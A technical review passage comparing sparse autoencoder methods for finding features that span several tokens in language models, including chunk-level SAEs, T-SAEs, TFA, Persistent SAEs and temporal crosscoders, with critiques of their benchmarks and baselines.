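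In a retrieval test, the researchers used cosine similarity between codes to pick out, from 749 candidates, another chunk from the same document as the query. The query and the correct chunk shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in the top five for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the T-SAE, the better of the two token-level methods, and 0.7% for random guessing. The test confirms that Cross-Chunk's code keeps the shared information when the wording differs, though its lead is unsurprising because its training task is nearly the same as recognising passages from the same document.

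Results on scientific papers help to separate the two changes. The researchers encoded papers from eight fields and checked whether the papers with the most similar codes came from the same field. On average, 70.6% of these neighbours shared a field with Cross-Chunk, compared with 67.8% with the T-SAE, 66.7% with BatchTopK and 66.6% with Mean-Chunk. The researchers also assigned each newer paper to the most common field among its ten nearest older papers. This was correct for 77.4% of papers with Cross-Chunk and 73.6% with Mean-Chunk, with both token-level methods in between. A longer span alone brought no gain here, and the improvement came from predicting the neighbouring passage.

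Mean-Chunk did best at recognising reasoning without the usual cue words. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning, the researchers selected one feature per SAE and set a cutoff that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded. They then had a language model rewrite the test passages to remove words such as "wait" but keep the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages, while the features of BatchTopK and the T-SAE detected fewer than 5%, about the rate allowed for unrelated documents.

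The design favours the chunk-level SAEs in two ways. First, the rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features, but nobody looked for equivalent triggers of the chunk-level features. Second, each document was scored by its highest activation, so a token-level feature has 400 chances to exceed its cutoff by accident in a 400-token document. If these chances were independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of documents would require a cutoff that only about 0.013% of unrelated tokens exceed. A feature with four chunks per document could use a much less strict cutoff, which 1.3% of unrelated chunks exceed.

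The researchers checked the scoring by averaging the token-level codes over chunks of 128 tokens and setting new cutoffs. BatchTopK's backtracking feature then detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original passages, but wrongly fired 24 points less often on passages that contained only the cue words. Scoring therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The T-SAE detected the most reasoning of any method on the original passages, which included the cue words.

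### From layers to positions

An average discards the arrangement of the activations within a span. A crosscoder can preserve it by giving each activation its own weights. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to describe several layers of a language model with one code. For a token with activations x^(ℓ) at the layers ℓ = 1, …, L, the code and reconstructions are

$$z=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}x^{(\ell)}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x^{(\ell)}=W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}z+b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}$$

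Each feature has one strength but a separate direction at every layer. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and penalises each feature's strength in proportion to the summed lengths of its directions. This penalty discourages features from spreading over layers without need. A feature with directions of length 0.45 at five layers has about the same total squared length as a feature with a direction of length 1 at one layer, but at equal strength its penalty is 2.2 times as large.

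Crosscoders were meant to reduce redundancy. If a feature stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten separate SAEs each represent it, but a crosscoder can represent it once. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most features changed direction gradually from layer to layer, so the crosscoder needed a separate direction for each feature at each layer.

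The same design can combine activations from sources other than layers. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) lists different models and context positions as options. Temporal crosscoders, presented in *Crosscoding Through Time* at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combine activations from different positions in the text. A different 2025 paper with the same main title combines activations from different checkpoints of a training run.

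The workshop paper's public abstract gives no equations, and the full paper could not be found. Replacing layers with w consecutive positions gives the general form, from which the paper's own version may differ:

$$z_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}x_{t+i}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_{t+i}=W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}z_t+b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

The function σ enforces sparsity. *fmxcoders* (2026), which develops another variant for layers, also allows any such function, including TopK. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors at all w positions, plus a sparsity penalty if σ doesn't fix the number of active features.

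With one position, this is a standard SAE, but with more, a feature can represent a sequence. Suppose a feature's encoder has a unit vector a at the first of two positions, a perpendicular unit vector b at the second, and a bias of −1.5. Activation a followed by b gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the feature fires. The reverse order gives −1.5, so it stays off, even though the mean of the two activations is the same. However, the feature can also fire without the full sequence, because the encoder adds the contributions from the two positions before applying the threshold. For example, an activation of 2a followed by one perpendicular to b gives 0.5.

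A lasting feature can have the same direction at every position in the window, and it then takes one place in the budget per window instead of one per token. Separate directions for each position are mostly redundant for such features. Directions can drift between a transformer's layers partly because the layers have different weights, but the model applies the same weights at every position. A temporal crosscoder must learn from data that the "physics" direction at one position is also the "physics" direction at the next.

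A dictionary may also need up to six versions of the same feature to represent a two-token phrase in a five-token window. The phrase can fit inside the window at four positions, or cross either edge with only one token inside, and each placement needs different weights.

The window also multiplies the size of the model. For five positions, 16,384 features and activations with 2,304 dimensions, the encoder and decoder contain

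$$2\times5\times16{,}384\times2{,}304\approx377\text{ million weights}$$

compared with about 75 million for a standard SAE. A standard SAE with 81,920 features would have as many weights as the crosscoder, which makes it a natural baseline. If the windows overlap and advance by one token at a time, the crosscoder also encodes each activation five times. The abstract of the workshop paper reports an advantage over other architectures on several tasks in its own benchmark, TempBench, including the detection of backtracking.

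### Order, location and range

The methods lose different information about the text:

| | Turn-averaged SAE | Chunk-level SAE | Temporal crosscoder, 5 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of activations within the span | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Location of a feature | Somewhere in the turn | Somewhere in the chunk | Position in the window, if the feature's directions differ by position |
| Share kept of a one-token feature | 0.5% in a 200-token turn | 3.1% in 32 tokens, 0.2% in 512 | All of it, if the budget allows |
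| Span that one code covers | One turn | 32–512 tokens in training | 5 tokens |

An averaged code still depends on word order, because attention has already acted on the words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce different activations and so different averages. But averaging discards the order of the activations themselves. If a chatbot refuses and then complies within one turn, the average may contain features for both but cannot show which came first. The choice of boundaries matters for the same reason. A turn ends where the speaker changes, while a fixed-length chunk can end in the middle of a sentence or mix two subjects.

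Someone who has kept the original activations can recover part of the lost location. Before the threshold, the encoder is linear, so a feature's response to the mean is the mean of its responses to the tokens:

$$e_j\cdot\bar x=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_j\cdot x_t$$

where e_j is the feature's encoder direction. If four tokens contribute 0.2, 0.1, 3.1 and 0.6, the response to the mean is 1.0, and the third token accounts for 78% of it. This works only for features that pass the threshold after averaging. A feature too diluted to enter the code leaves nothing to trace back.

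The crosscoder's short range is harder to fix. Its code cannot directly link an opening quotation mark to a closing one 30 tokens later, although, like a standard SAE's code, it can reflect earlier text that attention has brought into the five activations. Extending the window to a typical 200-token turn would require about 15 billion weights, several times as many as Gemma-2-2B contains.

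## How the methods compare in later tests (2026)

Three papers from 2026 each propose a new method and use earlier ones as baselines. Luo and colleagues retrained the T-SAE and TFA to compare them with Persistent SAEs. *Beyond Token Scale* compares chunk-level SAEs with the T-SAE, and *Crosscoding Through Time* compares temporal crosscoders with standard and temporal methods on a new set of tasks. Researchers usually know best how to train the method they invented, so a baseline may perform worse because its training settings were poorly chosen. Comparisons between two baselines, such as the T-SAE and BatchTopK, are less prone to this problem.

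### The T-SAE's high-level and low-level features

Luo and colleagues trained T-SAEs on the same models and layers as Bhalla and colleagues, again with 20% of the features in the high-level group.

| | Pythia, original | Pythia, retest | Gemma, original | Gemma, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Features that activate | 87% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Smoothness: high-level features | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
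| Smoothness: low-level features | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Autointerp score | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On Gemma, the smoothness scores of the high-level and low-level features match the original results to two decimal places. On Pythia, the high-level features change more abruptly than the low-level ones, which is the reverse of the original result, even though the contrastive loss should make them steadier.

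Luo and colleagues do not explain why the order reversed on Pythia. They weighted the T-SAE's two reconstruction terms 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the original formula weights them equally. This may be the cause, but the same change did not reverse the order on Gemma. They may also have mislabelled the two Pythia scores, which would be close to the original values if swapped.

The retest also measured how long the signal along each feature's direction stays raised in the language model. This measure separated Persistent SAE features with high and low decay coefficients, but it did not clearly separate the T-SAE's high-level features from its low-level ones. The T-SAE's high-level codes can still be smoother, as they are on Gemma, because the contrastive loss acts on the codes and can make them steadier without selecting directions along which the model's own signal lasts longer.

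On Gemma, the T-SAE's reconstruction was about three percentage points worse than BatchTopK's but only half a point worse than the Matryoshka SAE's (0.702 compared with 0.707), so most of the loss seems to come from the nested dictionary rather than the contrastive term. The T-SAE also left more features unused. On Pythia, 79% of its features activated, compared with 96% for the Matryoshka SAE, a difference of about 2,800 features. This may be partly because the researchers gave every method the same number of activations per step, while the T-SAE needs two for each example. If its reconstruction loss covered only the later token of each pair, it had half as many activations to reconstruct.

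Bhalla and colleagues used plots of a few features to show that the T-SAE follows changes of subject. Luo and colleagues measured a similar effect on the four-sentence text for which the Persistent SAE's slow states were 0.57 more similar within sentences than across them. After they subtracted the text's mean code from each token's code, the difference in similarity was 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level features and close to zero for the standard SAEs. The T-SAE therefore separated the subjects, but only weakly. If the four sentences were equally long and each had its own constant set of features, the similarity would be 1 within sentences and −1/3 across them, a difference of 1.33.

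The Persistent SAE's larger difference is hard to compare with the T-SAE's, because its states are running averages and the T-SAE's codes are not. The Persistent SAE also has 164 slow features, while the T-SAE has about 3,300 high-level ones. Averaging the T-SAE's codes and using only its 164 steadiest features would make the comparison fairer.

### A billion parameters compared with 16,384

TFA splits each activation into a part that it predicts from earlier tokens and a remainder. In the retest by Luo and colleagues, it handles each token in four steps:

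1. Encode the current activation and the earlier ones as dense codes, with one entry per feature.
2. Use an attention layer with four heads to combine the earlier codes into a predictive code.
3. Rescale the predictive code to fit the current activation as closely as possible, and subtract its reconstruction.
4. Encode what remains with TopK, which gives a novel code with 20 active features.

The decoder then adds both codes together:

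$$\hat x_t=D^{\top}\big(z_t^{\text{pred}}+z_t^{\text{novel}}\big)+b$$

TFA uses the same dictionary D for encoding and decoding.

TFA's attention layer works on codes with 16,384 entries. An attention layer usually has four square matrices, which at that size contain 4 × 16,384² ≈ 1.07 billion weights, the figure Luo and colleagues report. Attention applied directly to Gemma's activations would need about 21 million. In total, TFA was 43 times as large as a standard SAE on Pythia and 15 times as large on Gemma. A Persistent SAE adds only 16,384 coefficients to a standard SAE.

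The researchers gave all methods the same dictionary size and about 500 million training tokens. They then limited how many entries of the code the decoder could use. The table shows the FVE:

| Entries used | TFA, Pythia | BatchTopK, Pythia | TFA, Gemma | BatchTopK, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.238 | 0.929 | 0.294 | 0.717 |
| 80 | 0.415 | 0.931 | 0.340 | 0.729 |
| 320 | 0.703 | 0.931 | 0.369 | 0.729 |
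| All | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.623 | 0.729 |

TFA does badly with 20 entries because its predictive code is dense by design. Its full code has about 2,700 non-zero entries on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma. The 20-entry result matters to someone who wants to read the code, but it is not a fair test of how well TFA models an activation. The last row is a fairer test, and TFA is still behind there by about two percentage points on Pythia and eleven on Gemma.

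This is surprising because TFA would be a TopK SAE with one matrix for both encoding and decoding if its attention layer always returned zero. Adding attention therefore could not make the reconstruction worse if training found the best solution. The weak result may be due to how TFA was trained. With 500 million tokens, TFA had less than half a token per parameter on Gemma, while the standard SAE had more than six. Part of the gap may also come from TFA's shared matrix and use of TopK, since the other methods use separate matrices and BatchTopK. Training a TopK SAE with a shared matrix and no attention would show how much of the gap comes from the attention layer.

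TFA's novel code had autointerp scores of 0.74 on Pythia and 0.78 on Gemma. Luo and colleagues compare these with each other method's best score from three sets of features (all, slow and fast), which exaggerates the difference. But every other method still averaged at least 0.85 over the whole dictionary. The test leaves out TFA's predictive code, where *Priors in Time* places the information from context.

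### The T-SAE as a baseline for whole passages

*Beyond Token Scale* compares the T-SAE with BatchTopK, neither of which is the paper's own method. For tests on documents, the researchers averaged both methods' codes over the text, so averaging gave neither an advantage.

One test used 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields. The silhouette score compares a paper's mean distance a to papers in its own field with its mean distance b to those in the nearest other field:

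$$\text{silhouette}=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The T-SAE had the highest score, at 0.102, compared with 0.100 for Cross-Chunk and 0.086 for BatchTopK. All three scores are low, since a score of 0.1 means that papers in the nearest other field are only about 11% farther away than papers in the same field. The T-SAE assigned 74.4% of newer papers to the correct field and BatchTopK assigned 74.5%, a difference of about two papers. So the T-SAE's temporal loss helped little, if at all, in telling scientific fields apart.

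The two baselines differed much more on reasoning, where BatchTopK had a generalisation score of 46.6% and the T-SAE 25.9%. This score averages two success rates, one for firing on the rewritten passages that kept the reasoning but not its cue words, and one for not firing on passages that kept only the cue words.

Both scores are below 50%. A feature that never fires would score 50%, because it would be wrong on every passage with reasoning and right on every passage with only cue words. The T-SAE's score of 25.9% means its features fired on at least 48% of the passages with only cue words.

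This is partly a result of the design, because the passages with only cue words had to include words on which the features of BatchTopK and the T-SAE had fired. But this condition applied to both methods, so it does not easily explain why the T-SAE did worse. The scoring rule does not explain it either, since averaging the T-SAE's codes over chunks of 128 tokens before scoring changed its results by no more than five percentage points.

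If the T-SAE's features respond reliably to cue words, that would explain both this low score and its lead on the original passages. The test covers only five features per method, one for each kind of reasoning, and the selection did not favour the T-SAE's high-level group. Selecting features only from that group would test more directly whether the contrastive loss produces features that depend less on particular words.

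### TempBench and the detection of backtracking

*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces TempBench, a benchmark for temporal structure with two synthetic tasks and four real ones. Temporal crosscoders outperformed standard methods and other temporal methods on both synthetic tasks and two of the real ones. According to the paper, no other current architecture did best on as many tasks.

Synthetic data lets experimenters check whether a method has found the true features, because they know what those features are. But they also choose the data's temporal structure, so the synthetic results need the most careful interpretation. Patterns that span a few neighbouring tokens would suit a crosscoder with a short window, while a signal that fades over hundreds of tokens would suit a Persistent SAE.

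The paper's most prominent claim is that temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. This comparison does not show that crosscoders are better than the T-SAE or TFA at either task. The abstract also does not give the original rates, so the size of the improvements is unclear. If a conventional SAE detected 30% of cases, an increase of 40% would bring this to 42%, but an increase of 40 percentage points would bring it to 70%. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since lowering a feature's threshold raises both.

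A crosscoder could detect more backtracking because it represents the change of plan, or because it recognises common phrases. Its features combine several neighbouring activations, so one feature could respond to the sequence "let me try another way". The rewritten passages from *Beyond Token Scale* could distinguish these explanations because they leave out the cue words. If a crosscoder's advantage came mainly from common phrases, most of it should disappear on these passages.

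If steering with a feature induces backtracking, that is evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour and doesn't just accompany it. However, a crosscoder feature has a separate direction for each position in the window, while a standard SAE feature has only one, so an experimenter has more ways to steer with the crosscoder feature. A fair comparison would require trying the same number of directions and strengths for both.

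### What lowers a smoothness score

Temporal methods often do well on the smoothness score because their training or architecture directly reduces what the score measures. The score also penalises features that accurately track concepts at scattered positions. This scattered pattern motivated *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*.

Bhalla and colleagues interpret the score as an average Lipschitz constant for each feature. A Lipschitz constant is the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. This interpretation works for a standard SAE or a T-SAE because the code depends only on the current activation. A Persistent SAE's state also depends on earlier tokens, so its score reflects the decay rate as well as the encoder.

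This effect is large. Luo and colleagues report scores for the slow Gemma features of 0.263 before averaging and 0.034 afterwards, a ratio of 0.13. If features fire in isolation, this ratio equals 1 − λ, so λ = 0.87. That is within the range of the coefficients listed for slow Gemma features, so the formula can account for almost the whole improvement.

The same effect could improve an ordinary SAE's score without its encoder learning anything new. BatchTopK scores 0.14 on Gemma. If its features fired in isolation, averaging their strengths with λ = 0.99 would lower this to about 0.001, far better than any trained method.

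Averaging can also destroy information. When Dokme and Vishwanath applied a running average to SAE codes for video, the correlation between successive frames rose only from 0.277 to 0.28, while a classifier's accuracy fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. When they instead trained the SAE with a contrastive loss, the correlation rose to 0.299 and the accuracy to 20.2%.

With text, by contrast, averaging the codes of a standard SAE made it easier to identify the subject. The difference may come from what the classifiers had to detect. A subject stays the same throughout a segment, but actions such as pushing and pouring involve changes from frame to frame. A smoothness score is therefore more informative when reported with accuracy on two tasks, one that depends on lasting information and one on brief information.

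### Explaining tokens and explaining passages

Autointerp has the opposite bias and favours features that are active only briefly. Luo and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between representations that last across tokens and a test of single tokens. They also cite evidence that different features can receive similar explanations, and that an explanation may not hold for related inputs.

Autointerp scores also vary between papers. BatchTopK on Pythia scored 0.85 in the original T-SAE experiments and 0.91 in the retest, and the T-SAE rose from 0.81 to 0.87. This 0.06 difference is larger than most differences between methods within either paper, so a score from one paper cannot serve as a baseline in another.

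*Beyond Token Scale* uses a different score, based on whole passages of 128 tokens. For each feature, a judge sees an explanation and eight passages, four on which the feature is active and four on which it is not, and selects those that fit the explanation. If r⁺ is the share of active passages that the judge selects and r⁻ the share of inactive passages that it leaves out, the score is

$$I=\frac{2\,r^{+}r^{-}}{r^{+}+r^{-}}$$

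Selecting three of the four active passages and none of the inactive ones gives a score of 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86. An explanation that would fit any text scores zero because it leads to selecting all eight passages.

This score favours lasting features because the language model that writes the explanations is prompted to describe the topic, style or purpose of the whole passage, not to look for a trigger token. A feature for cancer research is easy to describe this way, but a feature for opening brackets has no topic, so its explanation will probably be wrong even if the feature is perfectly consistent. Reporting both scores for every method would help distinguish features that are hard to understand from those that suit the other kind of explanation.

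### Controls for a convincing comparison

If a method benefits from the order of a text, it should benefit less when that order is broken. Luo and colleagues tested persistence in standard SAEs on documents made of unrelated sentences, but they did not train a temporal method on such text. An equivalent test for the T-SAE would pair each token with one from a different document during training, so that the contrastive loss provided no information about continuity. If the high-level features still predicted subjects better than those of a Matryoshka SAE, the gain would have to come from something other than continuity.

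*Beyond Token Scale* uses shuffling to measure persistence lift, which is the probability that a feature is active in two neighbouring chunks of a document minus the probability that it is active in two chunks from different documents. Cross-Chunk had the highest average lift. The subtraction removes the overlap that very common features would have by chance, but it doesn't make common and rare features comparable. A feature active in a share p of all chunks can have a lift of at most p − p², which is 0.25 for a feature active in half of all chunks and about 0.01 for one active in 1% of them. A dictionary can therefore score higher because its features are more common. Dividing each feature's lift by its maximum would correct for this.

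When the classifier could use the whole dictionary, it identified subjects better from a standard SAE's averaged codes than from the Persistent SAE. Averaged codes are therefore a necessary baseline for any method that accumulates information.

Comparing a dictionary with a classifier trained on the raw activations shows whether the dictionary has made information easier to find. The codes of a standard SAE and a T-SAE depend only on the current activation, so they cannot contain information that is missing from it. A Persistent SAE's state can contain such information because it includes earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues found that the slow states formed clearer groups than the raw activations in plots of exam subjects, but they compared running averages with single activations. Applying the same running average to the raw activations would show how much of the difference comes from the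 SAE.

Differences in parameter count matter most when the larger model wins. A standard SAE for Gemma with as many parameters as TFA would have about 241,000 features instead of 16,384. TFA reconstructed worse than the smaller SAEs, so that result can be interpreted without a baseline of equal size. Such a baseline matters more for temporal crosscoders, which did win, because a standard SAE with as many parameters might also detect more backtracking.

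Matching the number of active features is harder when methods encode different amounts of text. Suppose a crosscoder uses 20 active features for each non-overlapping window of five tokens. A standard SAE with the same total would use four per token. But the crosscoder can use all 20 features to reconstruct each of the five activations, so one could also argue for comparing it with a standard SAE that uses 20 per token. The first comparison favours the crosscoder and the second favours the standard SAE. If the crosscoder wins both, its advantage does not depend on how the researcher counts active features.
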